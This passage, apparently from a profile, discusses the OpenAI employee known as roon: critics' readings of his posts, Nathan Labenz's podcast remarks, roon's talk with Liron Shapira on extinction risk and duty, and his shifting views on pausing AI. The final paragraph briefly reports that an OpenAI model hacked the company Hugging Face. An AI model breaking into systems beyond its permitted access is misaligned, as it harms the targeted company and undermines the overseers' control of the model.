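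Zvi thought this reply was very good and noted that it was more modest than the original post. The critics had some justification, because roon had written that everyone else "certainly shouldn't" feel in control. But they were drawing conclusions about a company from a post that roon said was about anxiety. Roon also said that he deletes posts when the risk of miscommunication is high, and he complained about people who keep screenshots. So the posts that outsiders still discuss are partly those that someone found striking enough to copy.

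Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who had tested GPT-4 before its release, went further in The Cognitive Revolution's *roon's Heroic Duty*. The episode dates from about December 2024, judging by its year-end listener survey and an advertised offer that expired on 31 December. In it, Labenz introduced a long conversation between roon and Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about the risk of human extinction from AI. Labenz acknowledged that roon was not speaking for OpenAI but found the conversation "quite telling." He heard a "main character mindset" in roon's talk of duty and in a remark about how cool it would be to say that one had eradicated polio, and he fears that this mindset is too common among people building AI.

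Labenz was also uneasy that roon put the chance of extinction below one percent partly because he expected the good guys to build powerful AI first. Labenz distrusts any argument that begins by deciding who the good guys are. His worry about roon seems reasonable. Roon told Shapira that he wanted to document the AI industry's "epic" and perhaps write a book about it, and someone who sees his employer's work as an epic may find that work hard to judge. But Labenz extended the worry to OpenAI's whole research team, and one conversation is weak evidence for that.

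Roon was more guarded in the conversation itself. He did not fully endorse what he had written to Leahy, and said that he was young and his philosophy was still changing. He had meant duty in a fairly ordinary sense, as working on a hard research project at full skill without being paralysed by the thought that it might fail. He said he had certainly not started posting out of duty, because "it was just fun". When Shapira recalled him conceding that Leahy had "cooked" him, roon replied that he was "partly being theatric".

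His views on pausing AI development also changed. He told Shapira that a pause was neither viable nor desirable. By July 2026, after an OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Astral Codex Ten described him as "spooked". He remained sceptical of any one company slowing down alone, but now thought that an old argument for waiting to pause until AI was nearly dangerous had held up well. The same article called him an "extremely-unofficial company representative". Nobody at OpenAI gave him that role, which he owes to his popularity on X.
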